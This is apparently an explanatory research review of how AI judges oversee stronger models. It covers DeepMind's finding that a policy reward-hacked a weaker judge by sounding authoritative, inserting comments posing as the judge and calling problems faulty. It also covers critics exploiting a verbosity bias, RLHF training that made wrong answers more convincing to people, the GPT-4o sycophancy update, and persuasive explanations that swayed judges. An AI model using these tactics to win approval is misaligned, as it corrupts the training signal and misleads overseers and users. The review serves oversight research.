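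The information could still be there in a form that these simple probes can't read. Results on PKU-SafeRLHF show that this is possible. In a comparison with four judges and 256 human labels, fine-tuning raised accuracy on that dataset from 66.7% to 75.3%, while a probe scored only 59.2%. On JudgeBench, though, fine-tuning also failed to help, and accuracy went from 54.7% to 53.7%. This makes it less likely that the probes missed something obvious there, although 256 labels may be too few for such varied problems.

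A judge may also lack the information only because it hasn't worked through the problem. The probes read the activations only just before the verdict, and these won't contain the solution to a hard maths problem unless the judge has already done the calculation. If the problem is within the judge's ability, more time to reason might produce the missing information and so repair the failure.

Judges' failure to catch ignored instructions seems easier to fix than their failure to catch factual or logical errors, though the comparison with JudgeBench only suggests this and doesn't settle it. A better test would give the same judges pairs of equally long answers. In some pairs one answer would ignore an instruction, in others one would contain a factual or logical error, and both kinds of fault would vary in how hard they are to find.

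Even when activations don't reveal the right answer, they can help show when a judge is guessing. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) trained probes on JudgeBench to predict whether swapping the two answers would change the verdict. When comparing a pair whose verdict would change with one whose verdict wouldn't, the probes ranked the two correctly 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. The four judges, all small, were right on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where order mattered, so a developer could send those pairs to a person or a stronger model. But the judges were also wrong on 31% to 40% of the pairs where order made no difference, and a warning about order wouldn't catch those errors.

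## What happens when a model is trained to please a judge weaker than itself?

In most of the experiments so far, judges assessed existing answers. These experiments measure how often a judge errs on those answers, but not what training on its verdicts would do. During training, the model being trained keeps writing new answers and drifts towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards, including things nobody thought to test for.

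Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's answers contains a trick that always wins the judge's approval, while the policy's other answers win approval 70% of the time. A test of 400 answers has about a two in three chance of missing the trick. But if each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its approval rate, the trick appears in more than half of answers after 20 rounds and in about nine tenths after 26. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also amplify rare successes.

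### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on verdicts from a weaker judge, Flash Lite. They used competition-style maths problems, half for training and half for validation. The policy reasoned in private, then wrote a visible solution ending in a final answer. The judge saw only the problem and the visible solution, and judged eight times whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable verdicts.

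In a second version of the experiment, a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided. In a third, a program rewarded the policy for matching the true answer, which shows roughly how much the policy could have learned from a perfect judge.

To track the judge, the researchers needed a measure that gives no credit for approving everything. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines four counts. TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and TN the wrong answers it rejects. The coefficient is

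MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to which answers are right, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 answers, 700 of them right, and accepts 630 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. The correlation coefficient between its verdicts and whether the answers are right is about 0.69. If the policy's answers then become more convincing but no more accurate, the judge might accept 690 right answers and 210 wrong ones. The share of answers it accepts would rise from 69% to 90%, while the coefficient would fall to about 0.44. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling coefficient as the sign of reward hacking.

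The coefficient also depends on the share of answers that are right, so it can change even if the judge's error rates don't. That effect should be small here. If a judge always accepted 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, its coefficient would stay between 0.68 and 0.71 while the policy's accuracy varied from 50% to 73%.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

When the policy was trained with the judge alone, its accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The judge's coefficient declined steadily. A policy trained on the true answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

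In a post about their experiments, Kenton and colleagues report that the policy learned to hack the judge in every set-up without a critic. At its peak, the policy was only about six percentage points better at the problems than the judge, so this failure doesn't require a large capability gap. They suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. If so, a better judge would delay the hacking but not prevent it. Their experiments can't settle this, because they included no judge that remained better at the problems than the policy.

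The policy learned to sound authoritative, take shortcuts and sometimes declare the problem faulty. It also learned to add comments written as if they came from another participant, such as the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody had changed the judge.

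Little of this is polish in the ordinary sense, and a judge could do well on LLMBar and still be vulnerable to it. As with the robot hand, training could have reinforced the comments simply because they worked, so they don't prove deception.

Hacking the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. The policy trained on true answers then earned much more reward on problems it had practised than on new ones, while the policy trained on the judge's verdicts showed a smaller gap. The researchers suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses may be the same across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. They warn that even a few tasks where the judge is easy to fool could therefore greatly affect the policy's behaviour on other tasks.

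### Weaker judges and other ways of judging

The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy learned to exploit this weaker judge faster. That supports the claim that weak judges are easier to exploit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the capability gap, because the change both lowered the judge's own ability and widened the gap. Separating the two effects would require the crossed comparison that Wang recommends.

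Training against a weak judge can improve a policy a lot before the policy starts hacking the judge. In one variant, a prompt told the policy to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training on the judge's verdicts raised it to a peak similar to that of the normally prompted policy. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win approval than defending a wrong answer. Once the policy had learned to ignore the prompt, it began to hack the judge as before.

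The researchers tried two changes to help the judge, and neither worked. They showed it two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. The policy exploited these comparisons faster than single verdicts, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. *The Comparative Trap* had similarly found that judges did better on LLMBar when they scored each answer alone. The researchers also required the policy to write in short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, but this lowered the peak and made the later decline worse.

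### Adding a critic

The critic helped. It was the same model as the policy, with a different prompt, and its reward was 1 minus the reward for the solution. Only the solutions matter after training, so the critic is used to make the reward more accurate.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up instead of falling, and the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer. The critic recovered

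(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the difference between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. The gain of two points is modest, but avoiding the decline is worth more. On tasks without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop.

The comparison uses three training runs without the critic, four with it and one on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the critic's peak is really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

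The runs also differed in speed. In the run with the critic, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Slower training may explain some of the stability, in which case the decline would come later. But when the researchers paired earlier and later versions of the policy and critic, neither seemed to improve much after about 40% of training.

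### The critic also exploits the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's success to the judge's bias towards verbose text. This is the closest link between the old findings about polish and the failure of a training run. Early judges had shown a preference for length on padded lists, and in a newer judge that preference was still strong enough to make its verdicts useless as a reward.

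Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, although they may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limits, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems, and when it could write more, it used bold text and emphatic language. With the weakened judge, it often invented errors. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training with debate probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the participants.

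When the judge was weak, letting the policy reply to the critic raised its accuracy nearly to the level it had reached with the standard judge and a critic but no reply. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, adding a reply did not help further.

Another experiment suggests why the critic didn't close the whole gap. It kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or too reluctant to change its verdict. Either way, a strong model's ability to recognise an error is of limited use if the weak judge doesn't act on its criticism.

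### When accuracy rises although the judge gets worse

Wells and others (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a different outcome. According to Kenton and colleagues, the policy became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, so the hacking got worse instead of better during training.

The two results are easier to reconcile if we separate two ways a judge can fail. A policy that hacks the judge gets wrong answers accepted, which removes the advantage of being right, while a critic that hacks the judge gets right answers rejected, which may leave some of that advantage. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and after the critic's training accepts 30% and 5%. It now rejects most right answers, but a right answer still earns six times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so the policy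 can keep improving. If the critic wins almost every time, as it did in DeepMind's runs without a word limit, right and wrong answers earn nearly the same reward and the policy has little left to learn from.

The experiments also differed in difficulty. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and others used easier problems, most of which their policy could already solve, and their judge could already assess the answers well. Kenton and colleagues think Wells and others therefore limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) to leave room for improvement. If so, some of the rise in accuracy might come from the policy learning to reason within that limit. DeepMind's policy had more mathematics to learn, so its experiment better represents a judge overseeing new abilities.

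Both experiments used maths, where a solution is either right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find persuasive or flattering arguments harder to resist on questions with no objective answer.

### Earlier evidence from human judges

People can also approve of wrong answers, and RLHF trains models on their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes more convincing to people. The study used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

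For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on chatbot users' general preferences and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests of each problem, to imitate how their evaluators checked code. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering then assessed the answers, with three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering assessed the programs, with ten minutes per program.

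The table shows how human verdicts changed after training. Approval is in percentage points and the other figures are percentages. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
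| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read but more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved and their mistakes misled people far less often.

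These small models were not more capable than the evaluators in general. The evaluators mainly lacked time, so the study is an imperfect test of overseeing a stronger system. But the study suggests that training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making the model better at its task.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute much of this. They reviewed the study's code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems and re-ran one of the three settings, they found no evidence for the original claim. They did not re-run the other two, so those results remain uncertain.

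The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critique disputes only the reason. If the bugs are as serious as Chandna and colleagues believe, the study shows that a badly flawed reward can teach a model to mislead people, but not that RLHF normally does so.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence from people who made decisions after consulting an AI assistant in a marketplace scenario. After RLHF, paltering (misleading someone with technically true statements) harmed their decisions more than before. Weasel words harmed them less, and the effect of empty rhetoric didn't change significantly. Empty rhetoric is the closest of the three to polish, so the result fits the idea that polish may level off while more substantial ways of misleading people improve.

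### Do larger policies exploit a flawed reward more?

These experiments didn't vary the size of the policy, so they don't directly test the premise that more capable policies exploit a judge more. Two studies from 2022 did vary it, using flawed rewards instead of AI judges, and their results conflict.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies of different sizes in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood glucose control and a video game. They wrote nine flawed rewards and compared each with the true goal. In five of the nine, larger policies scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true one. In four of those five, the change came suddenly as the policies grew.

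One of the traffic simulations had cars joining a motorway. The true goal was to keep commutes short, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller policies let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger policies stopped their cars on the slip road, so traffic on the motorway moved faster while the stopped cars never arrived. Testing only the smaller policies would have given little warning of this behaviour.

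In the video game, by contrast, a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible worked well even for larger policies, because surviving longer also earned more points. A flawed reward does little damage if getting better at earning it also brings the model closer to the goal.

The type of flaw also seems to matter. Pan and colleagues call a reward misweighted if it measures the right things but gives them the wrong importance. Only one of their four misweighted rewards misled larger policies, compared with three of the four that replaced the true measure with a different one, such as speed instead of commuting time. A judge that counts length a little too heavily resembles a misweighted reward, while a judge that scores plausibility instead of correctness has replaced the true measure. The numbers are far too small to establish a rule, but they suggest that the second kind of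 judge is more dangerous to train against.

But Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters exploited a reward model no faster than one with 1.2 billion. Several differences from Pan and colleagues' study could explain this. Pan and colleagues varied policy size by a factor of at least 100, and Gao and colleagues by a factor of five, so a sudden change could lie outside the smaller range. The hand-written rewards in Pan and colleagues' study also had specific loopholes that a small policy might be unable to use, whereas a learned reward model may have many small errors that any policy can exploit. Finally, Gao and colleagues compared policies that had changed by the same amount from the starting model, so their result doesn't show whether a larger policy would change more in ordinary training.

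Neither study closely matches the case of an AI judge overseeing a much stronger language model, but Pan and colleagues show that greater capability can make a flawed reward more harmful.

Later work complicates the picture for polish in particular. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. Performance followed the curve already known from reinforcement learning with a reward model,

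R = d(α − β log d)

where *d* again measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. A developer who trains slightly past the peak therefore loses little, but needs some accurate measure of quality to know where the peak is.

In the same study, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which supports the view that capable models depend less on polish. But correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length wasn't the main problem.

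More human preference data might postpone the peak, but it is hard to say by how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no explicit rule for its effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, showed the trouble with training on approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

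The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated these effects. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

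OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the positive results, and later called that the wrong decision.

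A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply at that moment, which may have little to do with whether the reply is true or good for them. The problem wasn't that people failed to understand a more capable model, since flattery is often easy to recognise and OpenAI saw the problem within days.

OpenAI also used approval both to train the model and to check it. The user trial measured thumbs-up feedback and preferences between replies, so it shared a bias with the new reward and was unlikely to expose what the model had learned from it. The expert testers' doubts were vague but more independent of the reward, and they turned out to be the better warning.

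## Can a good argument for a wrong answer win over AI judges and people?

The misleading answers in LLMBar were mostly fluent replies to a different question. A wrong answer can also come with reasons to believe it, like the argument in the note that property taxes are state revenue, so the state will pay for the flood barrier. Such arguments do persuade both AI judges and people. But where researchers knew the right answer, arguments won approval for right answers about as readily as for wrong ones, and at least one strong judge was hardly swayed by them.

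### Explanations attached to wrong answers

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 AI judges that can interpret images. Each judge saw a picture, such as a chart or a medical image, with a question and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was right. A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote the answers and got 96 of the 180 questions wrong without being told to.

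The judges also saw the same answers with 80 to 100 words of supporting text. For example, one question asked which country had the second-lowest GDP per capita at the end of a chart, and the explanation described starting from the lowest line at the right-hand edge and moving up one. Some explanations were plain justifications, and some were the reasoning the model had written while working out the answer. Others used one of 41 persuasion techniques, from expert endorsement to threats. As controls, the researchers attached generic filler or an explanation for a different question.

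The table shows the percentage of answers that the judges accepted, averaged over all 14.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 76.7 |
| Plain justification | 70.3 | 87.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 71.4 | 88.3 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 70.1 | 87.4 |
| Generic filler | 54.5 | 74.9 |
| Explanation from another question | 25.5 | 46.0 |

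Relevant explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 12 to 14 points. Filler did not, and explanations from another question made the judges much harsher, so the judges were evidently responding to whether the text supported the answer. When a relevant explanation was added, a judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had previously called definitely incorrect, compared with 10% when filler was added.

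Deliberate persuasion worked no better than plain justification. Three AI raters scored how much rhetoric each technique added, and the scores did not correlate with how well the techniques worked. A policy could therefore gain these judges' approval just by explaining its answers, without learning rhetorical tricks.

### A lower bar for every answer

The explanations might have made the judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or merely more willing to accept anything. Cai and colleagues distinguish these possibilities with signal detection theory, which treats a judge as scoring each answer for plausibility and accepting those above a threshold. Let H be the share of right answers the judge accepts and F the share of wrong ones, and let z convert a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

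d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ measures how well the judge separates right from wrong, and c measures how strict it is. With the averages in the table, a plain justification moves c from −0.46 to −0.84 but moves d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes judge by judge and found much the same. Strictness fell by 0.39 on average, while d′ changed by 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.26. The judges had lowered their bar, with no clear change in their ability to discriminate, which was poor to begin with.

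How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. If every answer comes with an explanation and the judge only ranks them, being more lenient toward all of them changes little. But a developer who treats the approval rate as an estimate of accuracy will be misled. If a model is right half the time, the average judge would approve 67% of its answers when they are given alone and 79% when they come with plain justifications.

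The table also suggests what training on these verdicts would encourage. Replacing a bare wrong answer with a bare right one raises the chance of approval by 19 points, while adding a plain justification to the wrong answer raises it by 13. A policy that can't solve the problem can still gain those 13 points. Once every answer has a justification, though, adding one can't raise approval any further, and right answers keep a 17-point advantage. The reward would then become worse at favouring right answers only if the policy found arguments that helped wrong answers more than right ones. Google DeepMind's policy found something like this when it trained against a judge on maths problems, but an experiment with fixed explanations can't show how often it would happen.

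### Which judges resisted

The eight open models were the easiest to sway. When they had an explanation to read, their acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 20 points on average. For four of the six proprietary models, it rose by 4 to 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted slightly fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation.

Relevant explanations had the same effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro as filler, so their content seems not to have swayed it, though it still accepted about a third of the wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Luna is a less convincing exception, because explanations did sway it on a second set of questions about locating objects in pictures.

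A judge could be good at the task and still be swayed by arguments for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 73.9% of the questions correctly by itself, more than any other judge, but plain justifications raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 59% to 67%. GPT-5.4 mini's acceptance rate changed by only about 4 points, but it had already accepted 82% of the wrong answers without any explanation. Those answers were its own mistakes, so it was likely to accept them, and its acceptance rate had little room to rise.

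Knowing the answer helped the judges more. The researchers chose 70 easy questions and had GPT-5.4 mini deliberately write a wrong answer to each, with an argument for it. The judges could answer 93% of these questions themselves. They accepted 16% of the wrong answers when shown no argument and about 23% when shown one, a much smaller rise than on the harder questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted no more wrong answers with an argument than without one.

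These results may underestimate what the judges can do, because Cai and colleagues ran the proprietary ones at their lowest reasoning settings. They had kept only questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly with extended thinking. With reasoning switched off, it answered 59% of them correctly and accepted 65% of the wrong answers before reading any argument. Much of its weakness as a judge therefore came from the reasoning setting rather than a lack of ability. When the researchers asked judges to reason before giving their verdicts, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers, but asking for reasoning in the prompt is not the same as turning on extended thinking.

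They also tested five warnings on ten judges shown the persuasive explanations. Telling a judge to be conservative about accepting an answer increased its rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average, and telling it to work out its own answer first increased rejection by 13%. If these are proportional increases, a judge that rejected 30% of wrong answers would reject about 37% with the first instruction or 34% with the second, still short of the 42% that the full set of judges averaged without explanations. Results also varied widely between judges. The conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection rate by 22.7 points, to above its level without explanations, and lowered another's by 1 point. Solving the question first probably helped so little because these judges got about half of the main questions wrong.

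### Stronger and weaker advocates

Small models wrote the explanations for the main questions in that experiment. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the plain justifications instead of GPT-5.4 mini, the effect was almost the same (12.4 points compared with 12.7). Grok 4.6 wrote the explanations for the questions about locating objects, but the questions differed too, so the results don't show whether a more persuasive model wins more approval. A study of legal arguments tests this more directly.

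Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each, which suggests that competent lawyers could reasonably disagree. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. An AI judge decided each case after reading the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, with the two arguments written by different models.

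The researchers assigned advocates to parties at random, so the merits of the cases should favour no advocate overall. If two advocates win *m₁* and *m₂* of their *n* trials against each other, the judge's persuadability is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

A judge's persuadability is 0 if the advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins. All 20 judge set-ups were persuadable to some extent. GPT-4o, the oldest advocate, was consistently the least persuasive, and GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive. In the most unequal pairings, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

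That is fairly good evidence that newer models argue more persuasively, although four advocates are too few to show a trend. Suttle and Lillis also cite earlier studies in which larger models were more persuasive, though the gains may level off.

A high persuadability score isn't necessarily a fault, because these cases have no agreed right answer and a judge is supposed to respond to the better argument. Some of GPT-5.1's advantage may have come from better legal points. When the researchers gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case and had it argue against the same model without the summary, the advocate with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons. Most of the differences were small, and only one was statistically significant by itself.

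Two law graduates also compared pairs of the arguments. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, so the AI judges may have been responding to something the graduates didn't value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, which makes them a poor standard for anyone else's judgement.

A low score can also be misleading, because a judge that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one will not favour the stronger advocate. To check for this, the researchers swapped the order of the parties in trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. In another test, they had each judge decide the cases without arguments, then gave it, in a fresh prompt, a GPT-5.1 argument for the party it had ruled against. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The Gemini row uses Gemini 3 Pro in the first column and its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the others.

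| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pairing | Verdict changes with order | Verdict changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro | 67 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 18 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 22 | 44 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 87 | 24 | 74 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 82 | 26 | 93 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 71 | 31 | 72 |
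| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63 | 58 | 82 |

GPT-5-nano's verdict changed with the order of the arguments more often than random verdicts would have, and it usually switched to the side being argued when it read only one side. Its figure in the first column, the lowest of any judge, therefore makes it look more independent than it was. Its verdicts also varied without any arguments, so some of its changes were noise. Noise can't explain the changes in Qwen3-32B's verdicts, because it gave its usual verdict 94% of the time without arguments and abandoned it 93% of the time after reading one.

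With two advocates, the stronger one had the largest advantage before judges of middling ability, because the weakest judges couldn't recognise the better argument and the strongest relied more on their own view of the case. Similarly, on LLMBar, the smallest LLaMA-2 model was close to guessing, while the largest consistently preferred the wrong answers. As a very weak overseer improves, it could therefore become easier to persuade before it becomes harder.

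The strongest judges' resistance also depended on how the argument was presented. When the researchers kept the judge's original verdict in the conversation and presented the opposing argument as the user's reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55% of trials instead of 11%. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict slightly less often, in 11% of trials instead of 17%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy. A developer can avoid this weakness by presenting the policy's arguments as material to assess rather than as the user's opinion.

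### People judging a debate

People, too, have to rely on arguments when they can't check the facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one written debate about one of four detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The participants hadn't read the stories and learned the facts only from the debaters, who were not allowed to invent any. Participants earned a small bonus for choosing the real culprit.

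The researchers altered one side's arguments in most of the debates. They added length, professional-sounding jargon or logical fallacies, or tried to anchor the reader on information from early in the debate. The altered side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect, so the researchers could measure the effect of the rhetoric separately from the truth of the accusation.

The alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers estimated this shift with a logistic regression, but simple percentages give nearly the same result. The side that spoke first won 67% of verdicts when its own arguments had been altered and 50% when its opponent's had. Half of that difference, about 8.5 points, is the average shift from altering one side. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points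 for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the results don't show which technique worked or whether all of them did.

The researchers also chose the debates for their effect on AI judges. Six models judged each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the effect of jargon or length in general. The selection is still relevant to oversight, because training against an AI judge also selects for arguments that sway the judge. The selected arguments swayed people too, but there was no comparison group of unselected debates, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed.

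The set-up also favoured the altered side because its opponent's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent could not point out a new fallacy or complain about the jargon. The set-up did not test whether an opponent who can respond protects the judge.

Speaking order may have mattered more than rhetoric. Participants chose correctly 63% of the time when the speaker who accused the real culprit went first, and 41% when that speaker went second. But the order was fixed within each story and there were only four stories, so some of this gap may reflect differences in how hard the stories were.

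Noticing the rhetoric might protect people. The 88 participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and those who had just rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased. Participants whose written reasons focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Looking for such evidence may help, or careful readers may just be more likely to mention it.

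### Did stronger AI judges resist the same debates?

The verdicts collected by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues allow a rough comparison of six AI models. For each model, 32 of the 64 altered debates favoured the side it had rejected in the original version. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to that side in 4 of those 32 debates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 13, GPT-4.1 Mini in 16, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 17, GPT-5.4 in 23 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 24.

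The selection guaranteed that some models would switch, so these counts are only useful for comparing the models. Even that comparison is limited, because each model gave only one verdict on each original debate. Still, the more capable model switched less often in the Gemini and Claude families but more often in the GPT family, so capability alone doesn't reliably predict how well a model resists a good argument for a wrong answer.

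Gemini 3.1 Pro was also among the steadiest judges in the legal study and one of the two that explanations of pictures did not sway. Agreement across three quite different tests is better evidence than any one of them. But a judge that is hard to sway can still be wrong. In the story about a missing briefcase, Gemini 3.1 Pro accused the innocent suspect in all 17 versions of the debate, including the eight in which the altered rhetoric supported the truth.

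### Are the most persuasive arguments less accurate?

The experiments give little support for the idea that false arguments are more persuasive than true ones. If they were, rewarding persuasiveness would directly reward falsehood. The rhetoric in the detective debates moved people towards whichever side used it, and explanations of pictures raised approval of right answers nearly as much as approval of wrong ones. In Cai and colleagues' tests, when the writer could see the picture, evidence-based persuasion raised acceptance of wrong answers by 14.9 points, slightly more than the techniques called misrepresentation (12.9 points) and false information (12.0 points).

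However, the instructions for those techniques also told the writer not to add visual details that the original reasoning didn't imply, so even "false information" had to stay close to that reasoning. The detective debaters could not make up evidence either. These limits kept the experiments controlled, but a policy in training has no such limits unless the judge can catch a fabrication.

In the picture experiment's questions about locating objects, the researchers also tried drawing a red box around the object named in the answer, whether or not it was the right one. The judges accepted 27% of wrong answers with no explanation, 42.5% of those with a plain justification, and almost 50% of those with both a justification and a box. This suggests that more convincing evidence might mislead judges more often. The box accurately marked the object the answer named, but it was no evidence that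 the answer was right. An argument can therefore mislead a judge without containing any false statements, and a fact-checker who looked only for false statements would miss it.

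## Does an opposing argument protect a weaker judge?

The judges in most of the persuasion experiments heard only one side. Debate, which adds an opponent, helped in some experiments but had no effect or did harm in others. It worked best when the opponent knew something the judge didn't and the judge could check it.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a model wins most often by telling the truth convincingly, so training models to persuade the judge should make them more truthful. Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed to determine whether the claim holds for a particular task. The theoretical paper *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored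 in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that a compelling lie can defeat the correct answer in some debates.

### From an ignored instruction to a hidden error

Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence summary of the flood barrier article, the model writes five paragraphs, and a critic objects that the user asked for one sentence. The model might reply that the extra detail is useful, but even if that is true, it doesn't answer the objection. The critic needs no special ability to raise the objection, and once reminded what to check, the judge can confirm it by glancing at the request and the response.

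A debate has more trouble exposing a subtler error, such as the summary that names the state as the payer and argues that property taxes are state revenue. The critic can quote the article, which says the town will pay, but the model can reply that the town only collects the money on the state's behalf. The judge then has to decide a point of law that the article doesn't cover. The debate helps only if the critic can reduce the dispute to something the judge can check, such as the wording of a statute.

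Irving and colleagues give a mathematical example of how this could work. A model states how many prime numbers there are up to a million, and the judge can't count them all. An opponent who thinks the total is wrong asks how many there are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. After about 20 halvings, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. None of the opponent's challenges will succeed if the model's counts are all correct.

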